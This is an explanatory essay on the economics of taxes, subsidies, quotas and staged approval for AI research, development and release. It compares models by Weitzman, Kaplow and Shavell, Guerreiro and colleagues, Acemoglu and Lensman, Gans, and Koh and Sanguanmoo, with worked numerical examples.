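# Taxes, Subsidies and Quotas on AI Research, Development and Deployment

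## How taxes, subsidies and quotas act on a developer

Governments use taxes, subsidies and quotas to change how much of an activity takes place while leaving it in private hands. A tax, such as a fuel duty, makes each unit more expensive. A subsidy, such as a grant for insulating houses, makes it cheaper. A quota, such as a catch limit for fishing boats, caps the amount. In artificial intelligence (AI), these measures would apply to developers, the companies that build AI models and sell access to them. A government might tax developers on their compute (the processing power used to train, test and run AI models), pay part of their research costs, or forbid training runs above a certain size.

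Such measures have begun to become law. According to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Virginia lawmakers approved what seems to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Most of the economics behind these instruments comes from the study of pollution, and it applies to AI well in some respects and badly in others.

### Why a developer may go further than society wants

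An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Faivre and Cen give the example of AEP Ohio, a utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres. Households pay that increase, so the company deciding how large a data centre to build does not count it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Under this Pigouvian tax, the company bears the full cost of its activity and chooses to stop expanding when one more unit would cost society more than it brings in.

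The harm from a powerful AI model is harder to price than electricity use, because nobody knows in advance whether the harm will occur. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models the problem as a technology that does either good or harm as it is developed further. The developer and the regulator both have to act on the probability that it is harmful.

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's interests can differ from society's. Suppose one more step brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 40 if it is dangerous. Society benefits on average only if the chance of safety is above 80%, the point at which the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). Now suppose the developer bears only a quarter of the loss, perhaps because a company cannot lose more than it owns. It then stands to gain 10 or lose 10, so it goes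 ahead at anything above 50%. If instead it bears the whole loss but gains 20, because the profits of success go disproportionately to the winner, it goes ahead above 67%. With both distortions, the threshold drops to 33%. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a developer may also be more willing to take risks than the public, which would lower its threshold too.

Courts could in principle close part of this gap by making developers pay for damage after it happens. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) finds that liability has an advantage over a tax because injurers pay for the harm that occurs, so the state need not estimate the expected harm. But the more likely injurers are to escape being sued, the weaker their incentive to avoid harm. In Shavell's model, the best policy uses liability in full and adds a tax only to make up the shortfall. That shortfall would be large for a catastrophe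 that bankrupted the developer or left nobody able to sue.

Competition pushes in the same direction. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a race in which a disaster strikes every firm alike and depends on the furthest point any firm has reached, while each firm's profit depends on its own progress. A firm that halts alone gives up its profit and stays exposed to the disaster. In equilibrium, all the firms stop at the point that the firm with the most to gain would have chosen by itself. The race is fairly mild because the firms share what they learn and can respond to one another at once. The result does not cover rivals who hide their progress.

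### What a government can tax or cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo represent a technology's progress with a single number, the technology level, which can stand for the amount of research and development or the extent of deployment. They assume that the level can rise but not fall. People cannot unlearn how to build something, and a technology can also become locked in through habit, networks of users, or the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can then copy. Irreversibility is a stronger assumption for some activities than for others, since a company can withdraw a chatbot from its website within the hour but cannot recall a published method or a downloaded file.

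A rule has to specify whether "one step further" means more research, development or deployment. Research is the search for better methods, mostly through large numbers of experiments. Development turns those methods into a particular model, ending in a final training run. Deployment is the release of the model and its use by customers. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs take only about 10% of a company's research and development compute, a figure that rests mainly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. If it is roughly right, a cap on training runs alone leaves companies free to use the other 90% to improve their methods. A charge on deployment is poorly targeted at catastrophic misuse, because it falls on every use of a model, including harmless ones, while the risk comes mostly from how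 capable the best models are. It is better targeted at job losses, which depend much more directly on how widely models are deployed.

The effect of a tax also depends on the unit taxed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens (the small units of text by which companies measure and price a model's output), considers a company that learns to produce the same thousand tokens with half the computation. The model would displace as much work as before, and a tax on tokens would not change, but a tax on computation would fall by half. Any measurable quantity is a stand-in for the harm, and Faivre and Cen warn that a poor stand-in leads to too little tax on harmful activity or too much on useful activity. Regulators have tried both computation and capability tests as measures.

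### One schedule for every instrument

Once the government has chosen a quantity, every instrument can be written as a schedule, a rule that sets what the developer pays or receives at each technology level. Let l be the level, U(l) the developer's gain from reaching it, and T(l) the tax due if the developer stops there. The developer chooses l to maximize U(l) − T(l). It takes another step as long as the step adds more to its gain than to its tax. The extra tax due for that step is the marginal tax.

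In this example, a developer's marginal gain at level l is 10 − l, so its first steps are worth about 10 each and later steps are worth steadily less. With no tax, subsidy or quota, it stops at level 10, where its marginal gain is zero and its total gain is 50. The table shows what it does under different schedules.

| Schedule | Tax due at level l | Marginal tax | Developer stops at | Total paid |
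|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Linear tax | 4l | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Rising tax | l²/2 | l | 5 | 12.5 |
| Subsidy | −2l | −2 | 12 | −24 |
| Fixed entry fee | 20 | 0 after entry | 10 | 20 |
| Quota at 6 | 0 up to 6, then infinite | 0, then infinite | 6 | 0 |

The total tax a developer pays is a poor measure of how much a schedule restrains it. The rising tax collects about half as much as the linear tax but stops the developer sooner. The entry fee collects 20 but doesn't change where the developer stops, because the developer has already paid it when deciding whether to take the next step. A fixed charge can influence the developer only by keeping it from starting, which would take a fee above 50. Koh and Sanguanmoo state the general rule that two schedules that differ by a constant give identical incentives to any developer that takes part. A government could therefore return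 the 24 from the linear tax as a lump sum, and the developer would still stop at 6.

By the same reasoning, a government could pay the developer 4 for every step it gives up instead of charging 4 for every step it takes. The developer would be far richer but would stop at the same point. Koh and Sanguanmoo also use the schedule to represent legal and administrative burdens, so an approval process that grows longer with each new capability acts as a rising tax.

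Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, describe a quota as a tax that is zero up to some quantity and prohibitive beyond it. This description also makes it easy to write down combinations of taxes and quotas. The 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* recommended a fixed tax together with a hard quota. The later version recommends an adaptive sandbox, in which the marginal tax is zero up to a limit that the regulator moves as its information changes. The blogger felipecalerof proposes a tax on research compute that rises steeply just below a hard cap.

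Faivre and Cen discuss a common complaint about corrective taxes, that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. In the schedule, a developer facing a marginal tax of 4 still takes its first six steps because each is worth more to it than 4. This is the right outcome if each of those steps does less than 4 in harm, but if they do more, the rate is too low. A quota removes the option to pay, but it also forbids steps that might have been worth far more than the harm they did.

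### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

In the table, a linear tax of 4 and a quota of 6 stop the developer at the same level, so a regulator that knew everything could use either. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, is the most influential analysis of this choice. It starts from that equivalence and compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity when the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs. The regulator sets each as well as it can beforehand, and the paper works out which leaves society better off on average.

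Weitzman measures a good thing, such as clean air, so for AI the natural unit is restraint: steps the developer could have taken and did not. Restraint has a benefit B, the harm it avoids, and a cost C, the profit and other gains it gives up. The slope of the marginal benefit is B''. It is negative, because the first steps given up are the most dangerous ones and later ones matter less. The slope of the marginal cost is C'', which is positive. Finally, s² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The advantage of the price over the quantity is then

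s² (B'' + C'') / (2C''²).

A positive result favours the tax and a negative one favours the quota. The formula adds up two effects. Under a tax, a developer does less restraint when it turns out more expensive than expected and more when it turns out cheaper, which saves s²/(2C'') on average. But the amount of restraint then varies, and because harm rises more when restraint falls than it drops when restraint increases by the same amount, this variation adds s²|B''|/(2C''²) to harm on average, where |B''| is the absolute value of the slope. A quota has neither effect because it fixes the amount of restraint.

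For the developer in the table, marginal gain falls by 1 with each step, so C'' = 1. Suppose marginal harm is 4 at level 6 and rises by 4 with each further step, so B'' = −4. The regulator's best guess is then level 6, which it can aim for with either a tax of 4 or a quota of 6. But each step is actually worth either 2 more or 2 less to the developer than the regulator expected, with equal chances, so s² = 4. The formula gives 4 × (−4 + 1)/2 = −6, so the quota is the better choice.

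If the slopes are reversed, harm rises gently (B'' = −1) and the developer's marginal gain falls quickly (C'' = 4). The formula then gives 4 × (−1 + 4)/32 = +0.375, so the tax does better. The table shows both cases when the steps turn out to be worth 2 more than expected.

| | Steep harm (B'' = −4, C'' = 1) | Gentle harm (B'' = −1, C'' = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best level for society | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Level under the tax of 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
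| Level under the quota of 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss to society under the tax | 6.4 | 0.025 |
| Loss to society under the quota | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of the tax | −6 | +0.375 |

In both cases the best level for society is 6.4, slightly further than planned. The quota holds the developer at 6, which loses a little. With gentle harm the tax is almost exactly right. With steep harm the same tax lets the developer go to 8, where marginal harm has reached 12 and the developer still pays only 4 a step. Steeply rising harm favours a quota because a fixed price can be right at only one level, and a small error about the developer's gains can then lead to many extra steps that each do much more harm than the tax covers. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be the efficient way to hire them, but too few might turn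 up, which would be a disaster.

Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it affects both instruments equally unless it is correlated with uncertainty about cost. If restraint tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, the quota becomes more attractive. That seems plausible for AI, since an unexpectedly powerful model would be both more profitable and more dangerous. In the gentle case, a covariance above 1.5 between the errors in cost and harm would make the quota the better choice.

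The case for a price over a quota is stronger when there are many independent firms, because a single price leads the firms that can hold back cheaply to do most of the holding back. Weitzman notes that this advantage fades when firms use similar technology and their costs move together, which is likely among the few companies at the frontier of AI. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that when several governments act separately, each should still follow the original formula for choosing between a price and a quota, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition would be hard to meet if the governments regulate the same few models.

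The blogger felipecalerof concludes that AI regulation should use hard caps for misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse, where harm may arrive suddenly, and taxes for unemployment and other harms that grow smoothly. But Weitzman's comparison uses the harm the regulator expects, and expected harm can rise gradually when the regulator does not know where a sudden harm begins. If a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm is equally likely to begin at any point between level 0 and level 20, each step adds 5 units of expected harm. The expected marginal harm is therefore flat, which favours a tax under Weitzman's rule. The argument for a cap is strong when the regulator has a fair idea of where the danger begins, and much weaker when it has none.

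### The reply that a tax need not be linear

Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's comparison of taxes and quotas depends on an arbitrary restriction. His tax has one fixed rate, but a government could publish a schedule whose rate rises, as income tax does. They propose setting the marginal tax equal to marginal harm at every level. The firm then stops where its marginal gain equals marginal harm, whatever its gains turn out to be. In both columns of the table above, this schedule would take the developer to 6.4, with no loss. If the harm is uncertain, the state sets the marginal tax equal to expected marginal harm instead. The outcome is then imperfect, but Kaplow and Shavell prove that no other schedule based on the level alone, including a quota, does better as long as harm and costs are uncorrelated.

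To set the rising schedule, the state needs to know only the harm at each level, whereas to set the best fixed rate or quota it must also know the range of costs that firms might face. Weitzman had anticipated the idea and conceded that there was no principled reason to rule out a full schedule of expected benefits, but the 1974 paper kept to single prices and quantities because they are simple, familiar and easy to understand. Kaplow and Shavell's position is more convincing for one firm whose harm the state can estimate.

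The case for taxes over quotas weakens when several firms add to the same harm. The right marginal tax for each firm then depends on what all the others do, and no firm knows its rate until the totals are known. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict the rate after a modest number of reporting periods, which is reasonable for weekly sulphur emissions but much less so for a few generations of AI models. The case also weakens when the state cannot tax the harm itself and must tax something related to it, as it does when it taxes compute or tokens. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, shows that quantity controls, such as bans and mandates, can then be the best choice.

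### What these models leave out

Both sides of this debate have pollution in mind and assume that mistakes are temporary. If a tax is too low, emissions are too high until the state observes them, infers something about the firm's costs and raises the rate. Kaplow and Shavell count this ability to learn and adjust as a further advantage of taxes. With an irreversible technology, the state can raise the rate for the next step but can't undo the steps already taken.

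The firm in these models also has private knowledge only about its own costs. An AI developer also learns how dangerous its technology is by continuing to develop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a linear Pigouvian tax can then fail even if the regulator set it perfectly at the start. The developer in the earlier example bears a quarter of the harm. It gains 10 if the technology is safe, and society loses 40 if it is dangerous. A tax of 6 per step makes the developer stop unless the chance of safety is above 80%, which is also the threshold society would choose. If the possible loss to society rises to 90 at a later step, society's threshold rises to 90%, but the developer's rises only to about 88% under the same tax. A developer that has become 89% confident after a run of steps without an accident would therefore continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

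Setting a tax equal to expected harm also requires an estimate of the harm's probability, and informed people differ widely on what that is. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the extreme risks of AI in which the 75th percentile estimate is about 100 times the 25th. For a harm valued at $1 billion, a probability of 1 in 1,000 implies a tax of $1 million, and 1 in 100,000 implies $10,000. A developer that believes the lower probability still responds to the marginal tax, but it gives less weight to the part of the disaster that would fall on itself. The regulator therefore has to know both what the developer believes and what it stands to earn to predict where it will stop.

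## A tax on releasing a model when developer and regulator disagree about the risk

A government can tax the expected harm from an AI model when the developer releases it, or tax the actual harm after it happens. The timing makes little difference if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk and the developer can pay. If they disagree, a tax at release is based on the regulator's estimate of the risk, while a later tax leaves the developer to decide on the release using its own estimate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem for one developer with a finished model. They find that neither tax leads to the best outcome, and recommend that the regulator limit the first release and decide on a wider release after seeing the results.

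### A release in two steps

Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer chooses how many people may buy access. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw it. Nobody knows at the start how much harm each user will cause to other people, but use produces information about the harm, so a larger first release gives a better chance of learning about it in time. A beta test is a first release to a limited sample for this purpose. The developer and the regulator both see the results, but they start from different beliefs. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

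Suppose each user values the model at 5 per period, after subtracting any harm they expect to suffer themselves. The developer is the only seller, so it charges 5. Each user causes others harm of either 0 or 12. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects a harm of 6. The developer puts the chance of harm at one in six, so it expects 2. By the regulator's estimate, the harm from each extra user exceeds the benefit by 1. An unregulated developer that bears none of the harm sells to everyone.

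In the general version, the developer also suffers some of the harm, and it tests voluntarily if its expected share of the harm exceeds the price it can charge. Guerreiro and colleagues give Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, as an example of a voluntary test.

### Why a tax on realised harm fails

A tax on realised harm charges the developer 12 per user if the model turns out to be harmful and nothing if it does not. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this tax produces the right amount of testing and release when the developer and regulator share the same beliefs, but in the example their beliefs differ. The developer expects to pay 2 and keep 3, so it releases the model to everyone at once without a test. If the model is harmful, the developer withdraws it in the second period to avoid another charge of 12, but the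 whole population has already suffered one period of harm. In the paper, some uncertainty remains even after a test, so an optimistic developer may also keep the model released for too long in the second period.

The regulator could try to offset this optimism by charging three times the realised harm, which would raise the payment the developer expects to 6. But the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to choose the multiple, and a developer that is certain its model is safe expects to pay nothing, whatever the multiple.

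Limited liability weakens the tax even when the developer and regulator agree about the risk. Suppose the developer also believes that the chance of harm is one half, but can never owe more than its revenue. It then has a one-half chance of paying 5, so it expects to pay 2.5 on average and releases a model that costs society 1 per user. Requiring insurance could make more money available for compensation, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

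### Why a tax on expected harm causes too much testing

If the regulator instead charges 6 per user at the time of sale, the developer's confidence no longer affects what it pays. A full release would lose 1 per user, so the developer holds back. After the test, the regulator can cut the tax to 0 if the model is harmless, and the developer releases it fully, or raise the tax to 12 if the model is harmful, and the developer withdraws it. Either outcome is correct by the regulator's estimate.

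A developer that bears some of the harm also underestimates its own share, and a tax set exactly at expected harm has to correct for this. In the second period, the regulator can avoid the problem with a cruder tax, set at zero if it considers the model beneficial and at the whole price if it does not. This leads every developer to make the right choice, whatever it believes about the risk.

The developer still wants a larger test than the regulator does. Each test user costs the developer 1, because it receives 5 and pays 6, and this equals the regulator's estimate of the loss to society. But the developer places a higher value on the information from the test. The regulator sees a one-half chance that the test will clear the model and make a gain of 5 per person possible, which is worth 2.5. The developer puts that chance at five in six, which makes it worth about 4.2.

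Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a sample of m users gives an answer with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the sample size that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1, so each extra user adds less information than the one before. If α is one half, the best sample size is proportional to the square of the value of information. The developer's preferred test is then about 2.8 times as large as the regulator's, as long as both use fewer than κ users.

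An extra charge for optimism could correct this, but again the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. If it charges everyone a single rate per user, the best rate is the one that suits the average developer, so the most optimistic developers test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few. Limited liability makes the tests even larger, because when the tax cannot exceed the price, a test user costs the developer nothing and only its own exposure to the harm can limit the size of the test.

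### How the approval rule reaches the optimum

Under the two-stage approval rule, the regulator controls the number of users directly. If it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it permits a full release immediately. Otherwise, it limits the first release to the sample it considers best. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

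Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator does, so each one sells exactly up to the limit, whether it is slightly or extremely optimistic. The regulator therefore does not need to know the developer's beliefs. The table applies each policy to the example.

| Policy | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Release to everyone | Release to everyone, even if harmful |
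| Tax on realised harm | Release to everyone | Withdrawal if harmful |
| Tax on expected harm | Test about 2.8 times too large | Release only if the test clears the model |
| Approval rule | Test of the size the regulator wants | Release only if the test clears the model |

The reason for preferring a quantity here differs from Weitzman's, which was uncertainty about the firm's costs. Kaplow and Shavell's reply to Weitzman, a marginal tax equal to expected marginal harm, does not solve the problem either. Each user adds the same expected harm, so their schedule would be the flat charge of 6 that causes too much testing. Guerreiro and colleagues do find a tax that works as well as the approval rule, but it is a quota in the form of a tax schedule. The tax is zero if the developer sells exactly the right number of licences, and otherwise it takes all the developer's revenue and the future profit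 it could expect from the test.

### What the regulator must know

To choose the test size, the regulator has to estimate the model's value to users, the harm to others, how quickly a larger sample reveals that harm, and how much the second period matters compared with the first. The regulator can infer the value to users from prices only if users understand how the model affects them. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who overlook harm to themselves, such as weaker memory from relying on a chatbot. The developer can then charge more than the model is worth to its users, and the regulator has to estimate the difference.

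The rule also depends on the developer wanting a test at least as large as the one the regulator wants. If a test has a large fixed cost, or the developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, the developer may not run a test that would benefit society. An upper limit cannot make the developer run the test, so the regulator would have to subsidise or order it.

A more serious limitation is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. The approval rule therefore gives the best outcome only if those beliefs are sound. If the developer's estimate of 2 is right, a full release would benefit society by 3 per user, and under the approval rule society loses this gain for everyone outside the test. If the test is inconclusive, the regulator blocks the release in the second period too. If instead the regulator's estimate of 6 is right, relying on a tax on realised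 harm leaves society worse off by 1 per user. Leaving aside the value of testing, the approval rule does better than the tax only if the probability that the regulator's estimate is right is above 75%.

A regulator can also be too optimistic and approve the full release of a harmful model. A developer that knew better would then have no financial reason to object unless it faced a tax on realised harm. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and the state can collect the damages. This is a good argument for keeping liability alongside approval, and it is stronger when the developer can still choose what to build.

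In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assumed shared beliefs but let the developer choose how novel its algorithm would be. More novel algorithms were more useful, but their harm was more uncertain. Approval alone led developers to build algorithms that were too novel, because they still ignored any harm too small to prevent approval. Full liability corrected both the design and the release decision. When liability was capped at revenue, combining it with a mandatory test still reached the optimum whenever a test was worth running. Separate approval was unnecessary because developers withdrew harmful algorithms themselves. The later result that approval is sufficient therefore applies to a model that already exists, and does not show that approval would lead developers to build the right models.

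### Gradual adoption across the economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider the same choice for a whole economy, where each sector decides when to switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful everywhere at once, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

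Let o and n be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_o and g_n their growth rates, and r the rate at which society discounts the future. Let d be the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of n, and p the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector is unable to switch back. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

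n − o > p [o/(r − g_o) + (d − 1)n/(r − g_n)].

The left side is the output gained this year by switching. The right side is the risk of being trapped this year, multiplied by the value the sector would then lose.

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and traps half of the sectors that have switched. This makes p 0.5% in the first year. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 3%. Damage ranges from one to five times output, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the least dangerous sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 40. At 3.8% growth, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

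Faster growth delays adoption in dangerous sectors because damage grows with the technology's capabilities. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) held damage constant in an earlier working paper, faster growth sped up adoption, and the whole process was much quicker. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI, since better models would also produce better disinformation and cyberattacks. But the figure of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on this assumption and on how slowly the economy learns.

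### What a tax on use can and cannot do

Companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. If the company's own share of the damage is c times output, the right tax per year is

p (d − c) n/(r − g_n).

With the slower growth rate, a sector in which a disaster would do damage equal to four times its output, half of it to the company, should start by paying a tax of about 71% of its output. After 40 years without a disaster, the rate should be about 12%. The total tax owed eventually falls to zero only if society learns about the risk faster than the technology grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that companies and the regulator agree on the chance of disaster. If a company were more optimistic than the regulator, its tax would have to be higher.

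They leave out taxes collected after a disaster, partly because such taxes may not be credible. By then, every company that can switch back has already done so, and collecting the tax would not change anyone's behaviour. A government might therefore not bother to collect it, and companies that expected this would ignore the tax from the start.

A single tax rate for all sectors is easier to administer, but it cannot change the order in which they switch, which depends only on the damage companies expect to bear. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Suppose a platform would bear little of the damage it causes, while a hospital would cause much less damage but bear most of it. A tax high enough to keep the platform from switching would also stop the hospital, and the platform would switch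 first as the tax fell.

Restricting use by sector can reverse this order. The government bans the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and leaves the others free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no testing. They prove that some such ban always improves on no regulation when companies in every sector bear less than the full damage. If the most dangerous sectors are also the ones whose companies bear the least, a ban does at least as well as any single tax rate. In general, a combination of the two works best. Separate taxes for each sector would do better still, but the government would need to estimate the damage in every sector. For a ban, it only needs to know which sectors are the most dangerous and roughly how long to wait.

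### When learning requires use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so it can learn by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that society discovers harm only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the population that has adopted it.

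Let b be the benefit per period, d the harm, μ the chance that the technology is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). The table shows what share of the population should adopt in the first period when b = 5 and d = 12, as in the earlier example, and δ = 0.9.

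| Chance of harm | No learning possible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Gans's model, the regulator in the earlier example, who put the chance of harm at 50%, should release the AI model to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues would have the same regulator run a limited test, mainly because a small sample reveals more in their model. With α at one half, a test on 1% of the people needed for certainty has a 10% chance of giving an answer. In Gans's model, adoption by 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm, so a small test is hardly worth running.

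Gans suggests where each assumption is likely to hold. Testing before release works well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same after release as in testing. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once everyone uses it. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. This position is closer to the approval rule than the table suggests.

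When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn more about the risk can make the best policy stricter or looser, depending on the regulator's initial beliefs. At a 40% chance of harm, a regulator that could not learn would allow full adoption, but one that can learn should hold back almost half. At 45%, a regulator that would otherwise allow no adoption should permit some in order to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a single decision to permit or forbid, which leaves out the option of starting small and expanding later.

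The case for speed also weakens quickly as the possible harm grows, even if society can withdraw the technology afterwards. Full adoption is worthwhile up to a 58% chance of harm if the harm is 12, but only up to just under 1% if the harm is 1,000. Gans's argument is therefore much stronger for misinformation or job losses, which a government can observe and respond to, than for a catastrophe in the first period.

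Gans warns that the prospect of liability for harm revealed through use can discourage innovation, and cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Gans's later paper *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025) is more favourable to taxes set before the harm. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, it concludes that such taxes can reach the best outcome when the government can set them without restriction. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion because developers in their model hold different beliefs and keep them private.

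## A zero tax up to a limit that moves with the evidence

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer is more optimistic than the regulator from the start. A developer can also become more optimistic later, because it runs the experiments and sees the results first. Its evidence of safety may be strong, or only strong enough to satisfy a company that bears just part of the harm, and a regulator that cannot see the evidence cannot tell which. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the tax schedule with the best guaranteed outcome for society, whatever the developer learns. They recommend the adaptive sandbox, which sets a zero marginal tax up to a limit that moves with the evidence.

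### A developer that learns more than the regulator

The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is beneficial rather than harmful. Both learn as the level rises, but the developer sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. The developer might run private experiments or receive the same results sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo put no further restriction on what it might learn.

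Let v be society's payoff and u the developer's. They assume that u = g(v), where g is increasing and convex, meaning that its slope never falls as v rises. Because g is at least as steep over gains as over losses, the developer gives gains at least as much weight relative to losses as society does. For any estimate of the danger, the developer therefore wants to go at least as far as society would.

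The tax at each level can depend on what the regulator has learned by then, but not on the developer's private evidence or on whether the technology later proves harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out taxes on realised harm because a regulator can collect them only if the technology goes far enough to reveal the harm, which is the outcome regulation should prevent.

In a simple example, society gets l if the technology is beneficial and −l² if it is harmful, with even odds. The developer enjoys the whole gain but bears half the harm. If μ is the chance that the technology is beneficial, society's expected payoff from stopping at level l is

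μl − (1 − μ)l²,

which is highest at l = μ/(2(1 − μ)). The developer's expected payoff is μl − (1 − μ)l²/2, which is highest at l = μ/(1 − μ), twice as far. At even odds, society should stop at 0.5, where it expects to gain 0.125. The developer would go to 1, where society expects to gain nothing.

If the regulator never learns anything, the sandbox is a fixed limit of 0.5. If a safety test becomes possible at level 0.6 and is right three times out of four, a regulator who will see the result should let the developer go slightly past 0.5 to reach the test. If the technology passes, the regulator's estimate rises to 75% and the limit moves to 1.5. If it fails, the estimate falls to 25% and the limit stays at 0.6. The test raises society's expected gain from 0.125 to about 0.22.

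### Why no other schedule has a better guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge a schedule by its guarantee, which is society's expected payoff when the developer's learning and preferences are as bad for society as they could be. A robust schedule has the highest possible guarantee. The worst case applies only to the developer, because the regulator still uses its own estimate of the technology's chance of harm to calculate the expected payoff.

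Their first theorem is that the adaptive sandbox is robust. They prove this by comparing it with direct control, in which the regulator uses its own information to decide when to stop.

No schedule can guarantee more than the best rule under direct control achieves. The developer may learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows, in which case a regulator in direct control could stop at the same point as the developer would under any schedule. The best rule under direct control then does at least as well as any schedule. Because a schedule's guarantee cannot exceed its result in any single case, it cannot exceed the result of that rule, which is 0.125 in the example without a test.

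The sandbox reaches this bound if the regulator sets the limit where it would have stopped under direct control, because a developer that goes all the way to the limit then produces the same outcome.

The harder case is a developer that stops early. Consider any plan for continuing from that point. Let A be the extra gain society expects from the plan because the technology might be beneficial, and B the extra loss it expects because the technology might be harmful, both based on the developer's evidence. Society should continue if A is greater than B. Let k be the slope of g at zero. Because g is convex, the developer values the extra gain at kA or more and the extra loss at kB or less. Its net benefit from continuing is therefore at least k(A − B), which is positive whenever society should continue. So if the developer stops, society would also want to stop given the same evidence. In the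 example, the developer counts all of A but only half of B, so it stops only when A is at most half of B.

This argument depends on the marginal tax being zero. A positive tax would be a cost to the developer but not to society, so the developer might give up a step that was worth taking.

Society therefore does at least as well when the developer stops early as it would if the developer continued to the limit, and exactly as well as under direct control when the developer reaches the limit. Averaged over everything the developer might learn, society is guaranteed at least the payoff of direct control, and no schedule can guarantee more. The regulator sets the limit without using the developer's preferences, so the same sandbox is robust for every developer the model allows.

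Society often gets more than the guaranteed minimum. In the example, a developer that learns the truth at the outset stops at 0 if the technology is harmful and goes to 0.5 if it is beneficial. Society then gets 0.25 on average, twice the guarantee.

The regulator needs both parts of the rule when it does not know what the developer stands to gain. Suppose the regulator adds a tax of 0.25 per step below the limit, and the developer turns out to receive only a tenth of society's gains and losses. The developer would gain at most 0.1 from the first step, so it never starts, and society gets 0 instead of 0.125. A very high but finite tax above the limit also fails, because some developer might gain enough to pay it. Subsidies below the limit preserve the guarantee, but they make a developer less willing to stop when it finds bad news.

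Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sandbox remains robust if the developer chooses how much to spend on learning. It also remains robust if a breakthrough could make a dangerous technology safe. The regulator then loosens the limit as it becomes more likely that a breakthrough has happened. They also show that a regulator that does not learn can limit several quantities together, such as the size of a model and the number of its users.

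### Why the entry fee disappeared

The 2024 version of the paper included a fixed fee, and the regulator counted tax revenue as part of its own payoff. It therefore wanted to collect as much of the developer's expected profit as it could without deterring the developer from starting. In the example, it would have set the limit at 0.67 and the fee at 0.22. The limit was higher than 0.5 because the regulator also benefited, through the fee, from the developer's profit on the extra steps.

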